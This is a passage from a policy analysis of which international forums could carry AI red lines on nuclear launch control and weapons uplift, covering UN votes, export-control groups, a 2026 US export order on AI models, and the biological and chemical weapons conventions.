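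The 2024 statement was narrower but included China. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two researchers at a Washington think tank, describes a year of "grinding diplomacy" before Xi agreed to it. Each government reported the agreement in its own account of the meeting rather than signing a joint document, so it is a political commitment with no procedure for carrying it out. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS reported in May 2026 that no follow-on discussions had taken place.

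A political commitment can easily lapse when a government changes, but the Trump administration has repeated the 2022 formula almost word for word. It did so through France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which a French diplomat delivered at the UN on 31 October 2025 on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers. The United States is therefore on record, under presidents of both parties, as supporting human control over both the information and the decision, while China has accepted human control only over the decision.

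The General Assembly's resolution on the subject takes note of the Chinese-American affirmation and of the French and British one, but cites no comparable statement from Russia, the other recognised nuclear-weapon state. Russia has long had a forum for making one in the P5 process, the regular talks on nuclear doctrine and risk that the five states have held since 2009. In January 2022 they jointly declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but that declaration did not cover AI.

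### The General Assembly vote and the two treaty conferences

Mexico presented the draft resolution to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, in October 2025. The Mexican delegate stressed that it would cost nothing and would set up no new mechanism or process (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that 115 states voted for it in the committee, but 8 still voted against and 44 abstained. The full Assembly's vote on 1 December was almost the same. Six nuclear-armed states voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

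The resolution goes further than the 2024 statement. It demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry them out.

The opponents gave different reasons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text paid too little attention to AI's potential benefits. They have a point, since the only benefits the resolution mentions concern verifying disarmament, and it doesn't mention the possibility that AI could reduce false alarms. But the three countries' own formula is nearly the same as the Assembly's demand, so the dispute seems to be largely about who may write the rule. The vote on a second resolution, about military AI in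 general, supports this reading for the United States, which had backed a similar text in 2024 but voted no this time and warned of a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". France and the United Kingdom neither opposed the second resolution nor abstained.

According to RSIS, Russia objected to the forum because it thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. This is a reasonable argument for using the P5, but it would be more convincing if Russia had proposed something there. China gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose about them.

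*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step and says rivalry and uneven commitments limit its effect. The resolution's most practical result may be that it put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. The general resolution led to a separate exchange of views in Geneva in June. Most of that discussion was about conventional forces, but Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* records that numerous participants insisted that humans make decisions about nuclear use. Autonomous weapons in conventional forces are also the subject of talks that should produce rules by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in Arab News.

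The NPT's review conferences suit some of this work better than the Assembly. They bring the P5 together with nearly all the states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and they already deal with the five's obligations to the others. France, the United Kingdom and the United States told the First Committee that they wanted the 2026 conference to succeed. A review conference could ask the five to publish their policies on AI and report on them at the next one. However, its final document requires consensus, which Russia alone blocked in 2022. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so the conference, like the P5, leaves out these four nuclear-armed states.

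The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the opposite problem, because all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference. The treaty's 75 parties held the conference in the week ending 4 December 2026, with 26 signatories and 46 observer states also present. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, the parties closed by warning of the risks of AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems", which include the stage missing from the 2024 statement. They also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

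Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. She pointed to a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French law on compensation for test victims, both from the preceding fortnight. The timing is at best weak evidence that the conference influenced either decision. Compensating victims also requires much less of a military than changing how it detects an attack, so we can learn little about AI from either example.

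### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. It does not mention AI, so it is a mistake to cite it as a commitment on AI. The understanding about human involvement in major military operations that the US Treasury secretary described was between Trump and Xi only.

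The fourth point could still be useful. The three leaders repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin acknowledged that the declaration was unambitious and not binding, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But China's foreign minister said that coordination would continue at working level, and Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

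AI in command systems would suit that dialogue better than the arms reductions Trump wanted. China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. A rule about who may order a launch does not depend on how many missiles each country has, so China could accept it without giving up that position. The dialogue would also include Russia, which said nuclear-armed states should have this discussion first. Washington and Moscow also need a subject for talks, because New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in early 2026.

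### Whether the membership fits

The smallest forum that includes every state able to break this red line would have nine members, and no such forum exists. Creating one would be awkward, because many parties to the NPT would see it as a reward for the four states that built weapons outside the treaty. Agreement would also be harder to reach than among the P5. If each state were independently 90 per cent likely to accept a text, the chance of unanimous acceptance would be 39 per cent among the nine and 59 per cent among the P5.

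The omission of the four nuclear-armed states outside the P5 matters. Missiles can fly between India and Pakistan in a few minutes, which gives both countries a strong reason to automate warning. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system. The law may mean only that officers have standing orders, but it comes closer to crossing the red line than anything in the P5's published doctrine. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily sign a statement about how it controls them.

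India and Pakistan have their own channel. Under a 1988 agreement, they exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January so that neither will attack them, and in 2007 they agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. They could easily add a promise about AI to these measures. It would also address the danger between them better than a P5 text, because each government mainly needs to know what the other will do. North Korea is the hardest case, and any approach would probably have to go through China or direct talks with the United States.

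Violations are hard to detect whichever forum is chosen. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but nobody can see from outside whether a person or a model made an assessment. Governments will not open their command software to inspectors, who might learn how to disable it. Even a government that wanted to prove its compliance would struggle, because the software it showed could differ from the software in use, which an update could change overnight.

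This matters more where states are more tempted to cheat. Leaders rarely want to give away the power to start a nuclear war, so they would mostly follow a ban on machines making that decision anyway. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, the fear that led to Perimeter. The temptation is far greater at the warning stage, because faster analysis gives a leader more time to think and a military advantage. The existing promises are therefore firmest on the launch decision, which states had little wish to hand to machines.

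### What a declaration can change

Defenders of declarations reply that a promise can work without inspectors. Armed forces write doctrine to match what their leaders have said in public, and officials turn that doctrine into requirements for contractors. If the requirements for a new warning system include a separate display of the original sensor data, engineers will build one, and it may remain in service for decades. The nuclear powers' votes against a resolution with no legal force give this argument some support, although voting against a UN resolution has few consequences for a state. RSIS infers from the votes that these powers wanted to stop the resolution from creating expectations, which would be pointless if nobody acted on expectations.

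The United States has kept the same formula through a change of president, and CNAS argues that an established policy lets diplomats discuss military AI without appearing to make concessions. But sixteen months after the 2024 statement, the commander of US nuclear forces called AI integral to the mission, and nothing he described conflicted with the statement. The statement covers only one decision, so planners can automate everything else.

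China's compliance is harder to judge. CNAS cites its poor record on earlier bilateral promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, as grounds for vigilance. Outsiders have some chance of noticing if the Pentagon departs from its policy, through American budgets, congressional hearings and leaks, but Chinese requirements for such systems are secret. The reply is convincing for launch authority, where doctrine and self-interest both favor compliance, but it is weak for warning and advice until a statement covers them.

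### A text that covers warning

CNAS suggests that experts from both countries should work out "what implementation looks like in concrete terms". One possible result would be a short political commitment with four provisions:

1. A person will make every decision to use nuclear weapons, and no AI system will be able to issue or carry out a launch order without that decision.
2. No government will treat an AI system's output as sufficient evidence of an attack. At least one source of warning will reach the people who assess it without passing through AI.
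3. Advisers will tell the leader which parts of a briefing came from an AI system, including any ranking of the options.
4. Each government will publish its policy for applying these rules, and its experts will meet the others' every year to explain changes and discuss false alarms.

The first provision restates the 2024 promise and extends it to transmission and launch. The second, which is the main addition, would preserve the independence that made a double alarm trustworthy in the arithmetic above. It also addresses the Western complaint about benefits, because a government could use as much AI as it liked to find launches that people had missed, provided it kept a second route. The fourth turns the Assembly's request for published policies into an arrangement among the states that own the weapons, which is where Russia said the discussion belonged.

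Pakistan's point about different practices is a serious objection to the second provision. A state with no warning satellites and only a few radars may not have two sources to keep apart. It could accept only the first sentence, promising never to launch on an AI warning alone. That promise would constrain it little if it planned to retaliate only after being hit. Military planners may also argue that any delay for human assessment could let a first strike destroy their missiles. That risk is real, and it is greatest for the states that keep missiles ready to launch on warning, chiefly the United States and Russia.

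Nobody could verify the second provision directly either, but governments would have more reason to keep it than most unverifiable promises, because a government that secretly broke it would increase its own risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Foreign intelligence services, legislators and journalists could also compare published policies with budgets and exercises.

The United States and China are the best pair to start with, since they already have a sentence to build on and wider AI talks in which to raise it. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could then bring in Russia. France and the United Kingdom have already accepted most of the substance and could join through the P5 process. India and Pakistan could adopt the same provisions in their own channel. The General Assembly could invite every nuclear-armed state to report on its policy each year, which would not require the P5 to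 accept a text written by other countries.

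## Weapons uplift in export-control groups

Export-control groups are suited to restricting some of the equipment that a weapon-maker would need, but they are a poor forum for a ban on releasing dangerous AI models, mainly because they regulate exports and leave published material alone. They are an obvious option for a red line on weapons uplift because help with a chemical or biological weapon, unlike a nuclear launch order, can come from a product that a company sells abroad or posts online. Officials who license exports have spent decades keeping such products away from weapons programmes. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), for instance, urges Australia to lead the response to AI-enabled weapons as it led on chemical weapons forty years earlier, when it convened what became the Australia Group.

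### From a concern to a licence

The Australia Group began after a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war showed that precursor chemicals and equipment had come from several Western countries. Its members agreed on a common list so that a buyer turned away by one country could not simply try the next. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, describes the committees that maintain the list. A concern becomes a control in five steps:

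1. A member proposes that the group control a product, and its officials explain how a weapons programme could use it.
2. Technical experts review the proposal. They look for measurable features that separate the risky versions of the product from ordinary ones, and consider whether buyers could get it elsewhere.
3. Licensing and policy officials from all the members decide by consensus at the Implementation Meeting, usually without needing the annual plenary's approval. Between meetings the group can use a silence procedure, under which a text passes if nobody objects by a deadline.
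4. Each government writes the entry into its own regulations. The EU combines the lists of all the groups in one regulation, which some non-members copy.
5. A company that wants to export the item applies for a licence, and its government decides. A government that refuses notifies the other members, which have a "no undercut" policy against approving a sale that another member has denied.

Members also use catch-all controls, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it suspects the buyer wants it for a weapon. These are useful for new technology because governments don't have to define it first.

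The closest precedent for an AI control is a control on software for DNA synthesis machines. The US Commerce Department proposed it in November 2020, the Australia Group adopted it in 2021, and Commerce added it to US regulations that October. Eleven months is quick for an international body, but the software did one narrow job on a type of machine the group already controlled, so the experts had little to dispute. Brockmann says controls on emerging technologies are harder to write while the technologies' defining features are still changing. Governments also hesitate to give up sales before they agree on the risk.

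Even a successful entry is weaker than a red line. Members keep full control over their licensing decisions, so an entry requires officials to examine a sale but not to refuse it. In a rare exception, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) do not, under its guidelines, authorise the transfer of production facilities for the largest missiles and drones to anyone. An export-control group can therefore adopt a real prohibition if all its members want one, but it would cover only transfers.

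### Who belongs to which group

| | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1985 | 1996 | 1987 |
| Members | 42 states and the EU | 42 states | 35 states |
| List | Chemicals, pathogens, toxins and related equipment, technology and software | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their parts |
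| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| China | Outside; application stalled | Outside; application stalled | Outside; application stalled |
| Russia | Outside | Member | Member |

The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement have almost the same members. Only Wassenaar includes Russia and South Africa, and only the Australia Group includes Cyprus and Iceland. Russia's membership is the most important difference. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia has been vetoing new list entries in every group it belongs to. Wassenaar still agrees on some changes. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, but nothing on AI models. Brockmann finds that the Australia Group, where Russia has no vote, has been the most consistent at agreeing on list changes.

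China applied to all three groups in the 2000s. Members worried about its record of spreading sensitive technology, the applications stalled, and China gradually lost interest. It joined a fourth group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also includes the United States and Russia. That group therefore has the best membership for AI that helps someone build a nuclear weapon, although Russia can veto new entries there too.

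American support has also weakened. According to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and sharply reduced their contact with foreign governments. This is a serious loss for AI controls, because most other members host no frontier developer.

### What a group could list

DNA synthesis machines are the easiest case because the Australia Group already lists them. The entries in its *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) are specific enough for a manufacturer to check a machine's data sheet against them. The control applies only when a machine, its software or the related know-how leaves the country, so a laboratory needs no export licence to buy a machine from a domestic manufacturer or order DNA from a domestic supplier.

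Specialised biological design software, including AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences, would be a natural next entry. Experts could define it by function, as they did with the synthesis software. The difficulty is that academic groups write and publish much of it.

Advanced chips are the scarcest input to AI training, and they would fall under Wassenaar. But most are made in Taiwan, which belongs to none of the export-control groups, and Russia can block additions to Wassenaar's control list. Chip controls also cannot target only biology models, because they slow the training of every kind of model.

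The Australia Group's list already includes technical assistance, defined to cover instruction, training and consulting services, even when given orally. The definition doesn't require a human instructor, so a government could argue that a company needs a licence if its chatbot teaches a foreign customer to use a listed item. No group has announced this interpretation. Even under it, the control would cover only specific information tied to listed pathogens, toxins and equipment. It would usually exclude general coaching in laboratory work, which may be what an untrained person lacks most.

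None of the groups lists the weights of a general-purpose model. An entry would need a threshold that licensing officers could apply. Training compute is easy to state but a poor guide to biological risk, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on other data. A threshold based on test results would track the danger better, but members would first have to agree on the tests, and companies would have to let someone run them.

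### The exemption for published information

The Australia Group's controls on technology do not apply to basic scientific research or to information "in the public domain", which anyone may pass on without restriction. Its software controls also exempt public-domain software and ordinary retail products. These exemptions are sensible because licensing cannot withdraw what is already widely available, and biologists could hardly work if they needed permission to publish.

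If a group listed model weights but kept the exemption, it would favour the more dangerous way of sharing a model. A company would need a licence to send its model to one hospital in another country. But if it made the model open-weight by posting the weights on a public website, anyone could copy them across any border without a licence.

The exemption's wording leaves two points open to argument. Some developers' licences limit who may redistribute a model, and such a model may not qualify as public domain, although the list's definition says that copyright alone does not disqualify software. The first upload may also count as an export, since the weights are not yet public when it begins. Members could settle both points by narrowing the exemption. The United States once did this for encryption software, keeping it under control even after publication. It later reduced that control to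 little more than a duty to notify the government, partly because the software had spread anyway.

The exemption matters more because open-weight models lag by months rather than years. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. It puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer lag. These figures don't measure biological uplift, where the lag could be longer or shorter, and they leave out models that companies have not released.

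The Australia Group held its last two meetings in January and June 2026. On that schedule, a new concern would wait about three months on average for the next meeting, which is as long as the lag that Raschka found. The silence procedure could save some of that time, but technical review and national regulation would add more. By the time customs officers had a rule about a closed model, an open-weight model with similar abilities might already be on the internet. The best open-weight models come from China, whose companies would not be subject to the rule.

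### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States has tried two ways of controlling models by itself. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The threshold for models was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Commerce Department also planned to exempt closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones. With open-weight models three months behind closed ones, a controlled model would soon have become exempt.

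This was a public regulation with a stated threshold, so companies could work out in advance whether it applied to them. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that the regulation also divided allies, putting western European countries in the first tier and much of eastern Europe in the second, although they all shared a single market.

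The rule was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A government acting alone can adopt a control quickly, but the next government can drop it just as quickly. An entry on a group's list is harder to remove because removing it, like adding it, requires consensus.

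### Eighteen days in June 2026

The Australia Group held its 2026 plenary in Paris from 8 to 12 June. The chair's closing statement (Australia Group, 2026) records that participants discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". On the last day of the meeting, the US government imposed export controls on two AI models by letter.

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small set of organisations working on cyberdefence. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. The government was therefore concerned about hacking, but officials could write the same kind of letter about biological uplift.

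According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

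No export-control group could have acted as fast as Commerce did, but the legal basis was much weaker than the speed suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to require a licence for every foreigner.

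Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the weights never left Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the statute's consultation and notice procedure and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

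Anthropic's answer to that last question was yes. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of the Chinese model that now leads the open-weight field. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If the finding is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company.

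Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He believes companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework that followed is voluntary only in name.

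Export control therefore also restricted release inside the United States for a time, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. A company that verified nationality could keep serving Americans, including an American who wanted to make a weapon. The government could also count on Anthropic to obey within hours and switch its model off, which is impossible once a developer has published the model's weights.

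The United States neither consulted its allies nor warned them before issuing the June order, which treated a British hospital the same way as a Russian intelligence service. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure that they needed to control better. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions. AI Frontiers points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so American controls on models depend in the long run on countries that the order shut out.

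### Which prohibitions the groups can carry

"No weapons uplift" can mean at least three prohibitions. One forbids supplying a dangerous tool to a suspected weapons programme abroad. Export-control groups were created to prevent such transfers, and the Australia Group could extend its controls to unpublished biological design software without changing how the group works. Its catch-all controls may already allow members to stop such a sale.

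Another red line forbids the public release of a model that gives serious weapons uplift. The export-control groups fail here because China is outside the Australia Group, and because the group defines an "export" as a shipment or transmission out of the country. Most of the releases that would still be covered fall under the exemption for published information. A third red line forbids building such a model at all, but a company that trains a model in its own country and keeps it there doesn't need an export licence.

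The groups could still help with the second prohibition without hosting it. Their technical experts could agree on what counts as serious uplift, and governments could then use that definition in domestic rules on release. China could adopt the definition without joining the groups. Since 2014, the Australia Group has let non-members declare that they follow its guidelines and lists. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025. China has already brought its control lists closer to those of the groups, although it would probably resist publicly declaring adherence to a group that has never admitted it.

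### Controls outside the blocked groups

When Russia vetoes a proposed entry in Wassenaar, governments get round the veto by putting the same text into their national rules. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states did this in 2025. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the EU did so on 8 September that year, when the Commission added quantum computers, chip-making equipment and advanced computing chips to its list.

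For AI, this may be the most practical use of a blocked group, because members get a shared technical text that the objector cannot stop willing governments from using. American and European officials had earlier considered going further by expelling Russia or carrying on without it. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls this idea "Wassenaar minus one". SIPRI finds that proposals for replacement bodies have gained little support.

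Matching controls leave gaps wherever countries' control lists differ. More than half of EU members have national controls beyond the common list, and the Commission warns that an exporter can move an item through a member state that does not control it. Exploiting such a gap takes a shipment and some paperwork for machines, but only a file transfer for model weights. Matching controls also do not bind China, which did not take part in the discussions that produced them.

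### The complaint about denied technology

Developing countries have objected to these groups since the 1980s because a few dozen mostly rich states decide what everyone else may buy, in confidential meetings where the buyers have no vote. China took up the complaint in the General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. All three express concern about "undue" restrictions on such uses, according to SIPRI. No Australia Group member voted for any of them, but Kazakhstan, then the only non-member that had formally adopted the group's rules, voted for all three. A Chinese white paper, reproduced by China Daily (2021), argues that the UN should have the central role in balancing non-proliferation against peaceful uses.

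China's own export controls make it an awkward advocate for this cause. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of a growing list of critical minerals, going well beyond anything the groups agreed, and according to SIPRI it has used these controls to retaliate against the United States and Japan. But the complaint predates China's campaign and doesn't depend on China's conduct. In its defence, the Australia Group can point out that India and Mexico were once sceptical and later joined, and that countries with reliable controls often find it easier to buy sensitive equipment.

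That defence works better for laboratory equipment than for AI. Members of the Australia Group promise not to impede trade that could not contribute to a weapon. They can mostly keep this promise for a fermenter or a synthesis machine, because an official can assess one buyer and one purpose. A general-purpose model helps the same customer to write software, diagnose patients and perhaps misuse biology, so a government that withholds the model blocks all of these uses. A control on the weights of frontier models would therefore give the complaint more force than any earlier entry on the lists. Negotiators could reduce the damage by controlling only specialised biological software, or by letting foreign hospitals and universities use a safeguarded model remotely while its weights stay with the developer.

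## Weapons uplift under the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions

Unlike the Australia Group, the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons both include China. The United States, Russia and nearly every other state also belong to both, and all members must outlaw the weapons at home. But neither treaty mentions AI, and it is unsettled whether releasing a model that gives serious uplift could breach them. The treaties are therefore more useful as a legal basis for national rules on model release than as a place to write those rules in detail.

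### What the two treaties forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and had 189 parties as of September 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties.

Both treaties define what they ban by purpose. Under Article I of the BWC, a state may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A laboratory can therefore keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine, but not to use in an attack. The CWC treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose.

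Bans of this kind still apply when the technology changes. The parties to the BWC have repeatedly agreed at their review conferences that Article I covers relevant developments in every field of science. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen as a weapon, the pathogen is already illegal, and only the model's legal status is in doubt.

The treaties also forbid states to help others and require them to pass laws at home, but the wording differs.

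| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Helping others | Article III forbids states to transfer the banned items to anyone, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation to acquire them | Article I forbids states to help anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty bans |
| Laws at home | Article IV requires states to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of the banned items on their territory | Article VII requires states to forbid people and companies to do anything that the treaty forbids a state to do, and to make it a crime |

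The two conventions differ when an AI model helps a lone attacker. The BWC bans assistance only to states and international organisations, so coaching an individual falls outside its literal terms. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 partly filled this gap in 2004 by requiring every state to outlaw weapon-making by non-state actors and any help with it. The CWC bars states from helping anyone make chemical weapons. It also requires each state to forbid its companies from doing what the state itself may not do, so the state's criminal law has to cover a company that assists a weapon-maker.

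### Whether a release is a breach

On a narrow reading, neither a company that releases a general-purpose model nor the government that allows it breaks either treaty. A model is not a pathogen, a toxic chemical or equipment designed for hostile use. The treaties bind states, and a government does not usually answer for a private company's acts unless it directs or adopts them. Assistance also normally implies knowing what one is helping with. American law, for instance, punishes anyone who "knowingly" assists a foreign state or an organisation to acquire a biological weapon. Courts do not treat the publisher of a microbiology textbook as an accomplice to whatever a reader does with it. Article X of the BWC also gives states a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

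The broad reading starts from the state's duty to prevent. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model would let an untrained person do serious work towards a weapon. If the government sees the results and still lets the developer publish the weights, it has arguably failed to take a necessary measure. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about genocide in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's case against Serbia, holding that a state must use the means reasonably available to it once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk. Governments have also sometimes controlled scientific publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required a virologist to get an export licence before he published a paper on bird flu.

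Statements from past review conferences support both sides. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), written by the chair of talks on strengthening the convention, notes that the conferences called for controls to ensure that states authorise relevant transfers only for permitted uses. An open release could hardly meet that standard, because a developer that publishes weights cannot check what any recipient intends. But the draft also notes that the conferences warned against using Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes.

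The two readings give different answers mainly for open-weight models.

| What the company does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts a model for a customer it knows is making a weapon | A crime under the laws that states must have; a state without such a law is in breach | The same |
| Publishes a model's weights after its own tests showed serious uplift | No breach, because the company had no particular weapon-maker in mind | The state is in breach if it knew the results and could have stopped the release |
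| Offers a model with strong safeguards, which a user gets round | No breach | Probably no breach, if the state required reasonable safeguards |

A government lawyer today would probably choose the narrow reading, which fits the way states have usually treated books and journals. The broad reading is a serious argument in the second case, because the state had a warning and nobody can recall the model afterwards. But in the Bosnian case the court also held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. If the same rule applied here, nobody could establish a failure to prevent until after an attack, although a state could still be in breach earlier for having no adequate law.

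The parties to the two conventions would have to decide for themselves what the treaties require, because no court is likely to settle the question. Complaints under the BWC go to the Security Council, and a dispute under the CWC reaches the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree.

### One inspectorate and one small office

The CWC has a much better-equipped institution for this work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has a Scientific Advisory Board and about 500 staff, including inspectors who visit declared chemical plants. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, which could in theory include an AI company's offices. However, no state has ever requested one, and the inspectors are trained to examine chemical plants rather than language models.

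The CWC's schedules, which list the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection, are easier to change than the treaty itself. A change passes if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference can decide by a two-thirds vote. Members added the Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, about 20 months after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. But the schedules list only chemicals, so members could not use this procedure for an AI model.

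The BWC's Implementation Support Unit has only three permanent officials and a fourth whose post runs until 2027. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, as Russia did in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against and the other ten members abstained. A complaint about an American or Chinese AI developer would face a veto from the developer's own government.

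### The chemical organisation's advisers on AI

The OPCW has also done more on AI. In April 2024 its experts met IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and academics, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group. Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference on AI and the convention in Rabat that October. On the Scientific Advisory Board's recommendation, the director-general then set up a temporary working group of 15 experts, whose mandate began on 1 January 2025. The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records that the group met that June in Shanghai, at an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS countries. The Australia Group, which does not include China, could hardly have met there.

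The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026. It has 120 pages and 16 recommendations, according to an OPCW presentation (2026). The experts' terms of reference covered AI tools for the organisation's own work, governance and responsible use, and the risks and indicators of misuse. One finding is that responsible adoption of AI requires infrastructure, expertise and governance. This is sound advice for an inspectorate buying software, but developers would need more specific guidance to decide which models to withhold.

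The work on indicators of misuse is the most useful part for a red line. Governments need to agree on what counts as dangerous help before they can forbid it, and the OPCW's advisers come from countries that would never accept a definition written by the Australia Group. An advisory board cannot forbid anything itself, so member states would have to turn its advice into a decision or national law.

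### The biological convention's working group

In 2022 the BWC's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention by consensus. Its seven topics include scientific developments, verification and national implementation. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but its December session that year closed without a final report and with about half of the draft agreed, according to Guthrie's (2025) daily reports on the meetings. His reporting service, CBW Events (2026), described "modest progress" at a session in February 2026.

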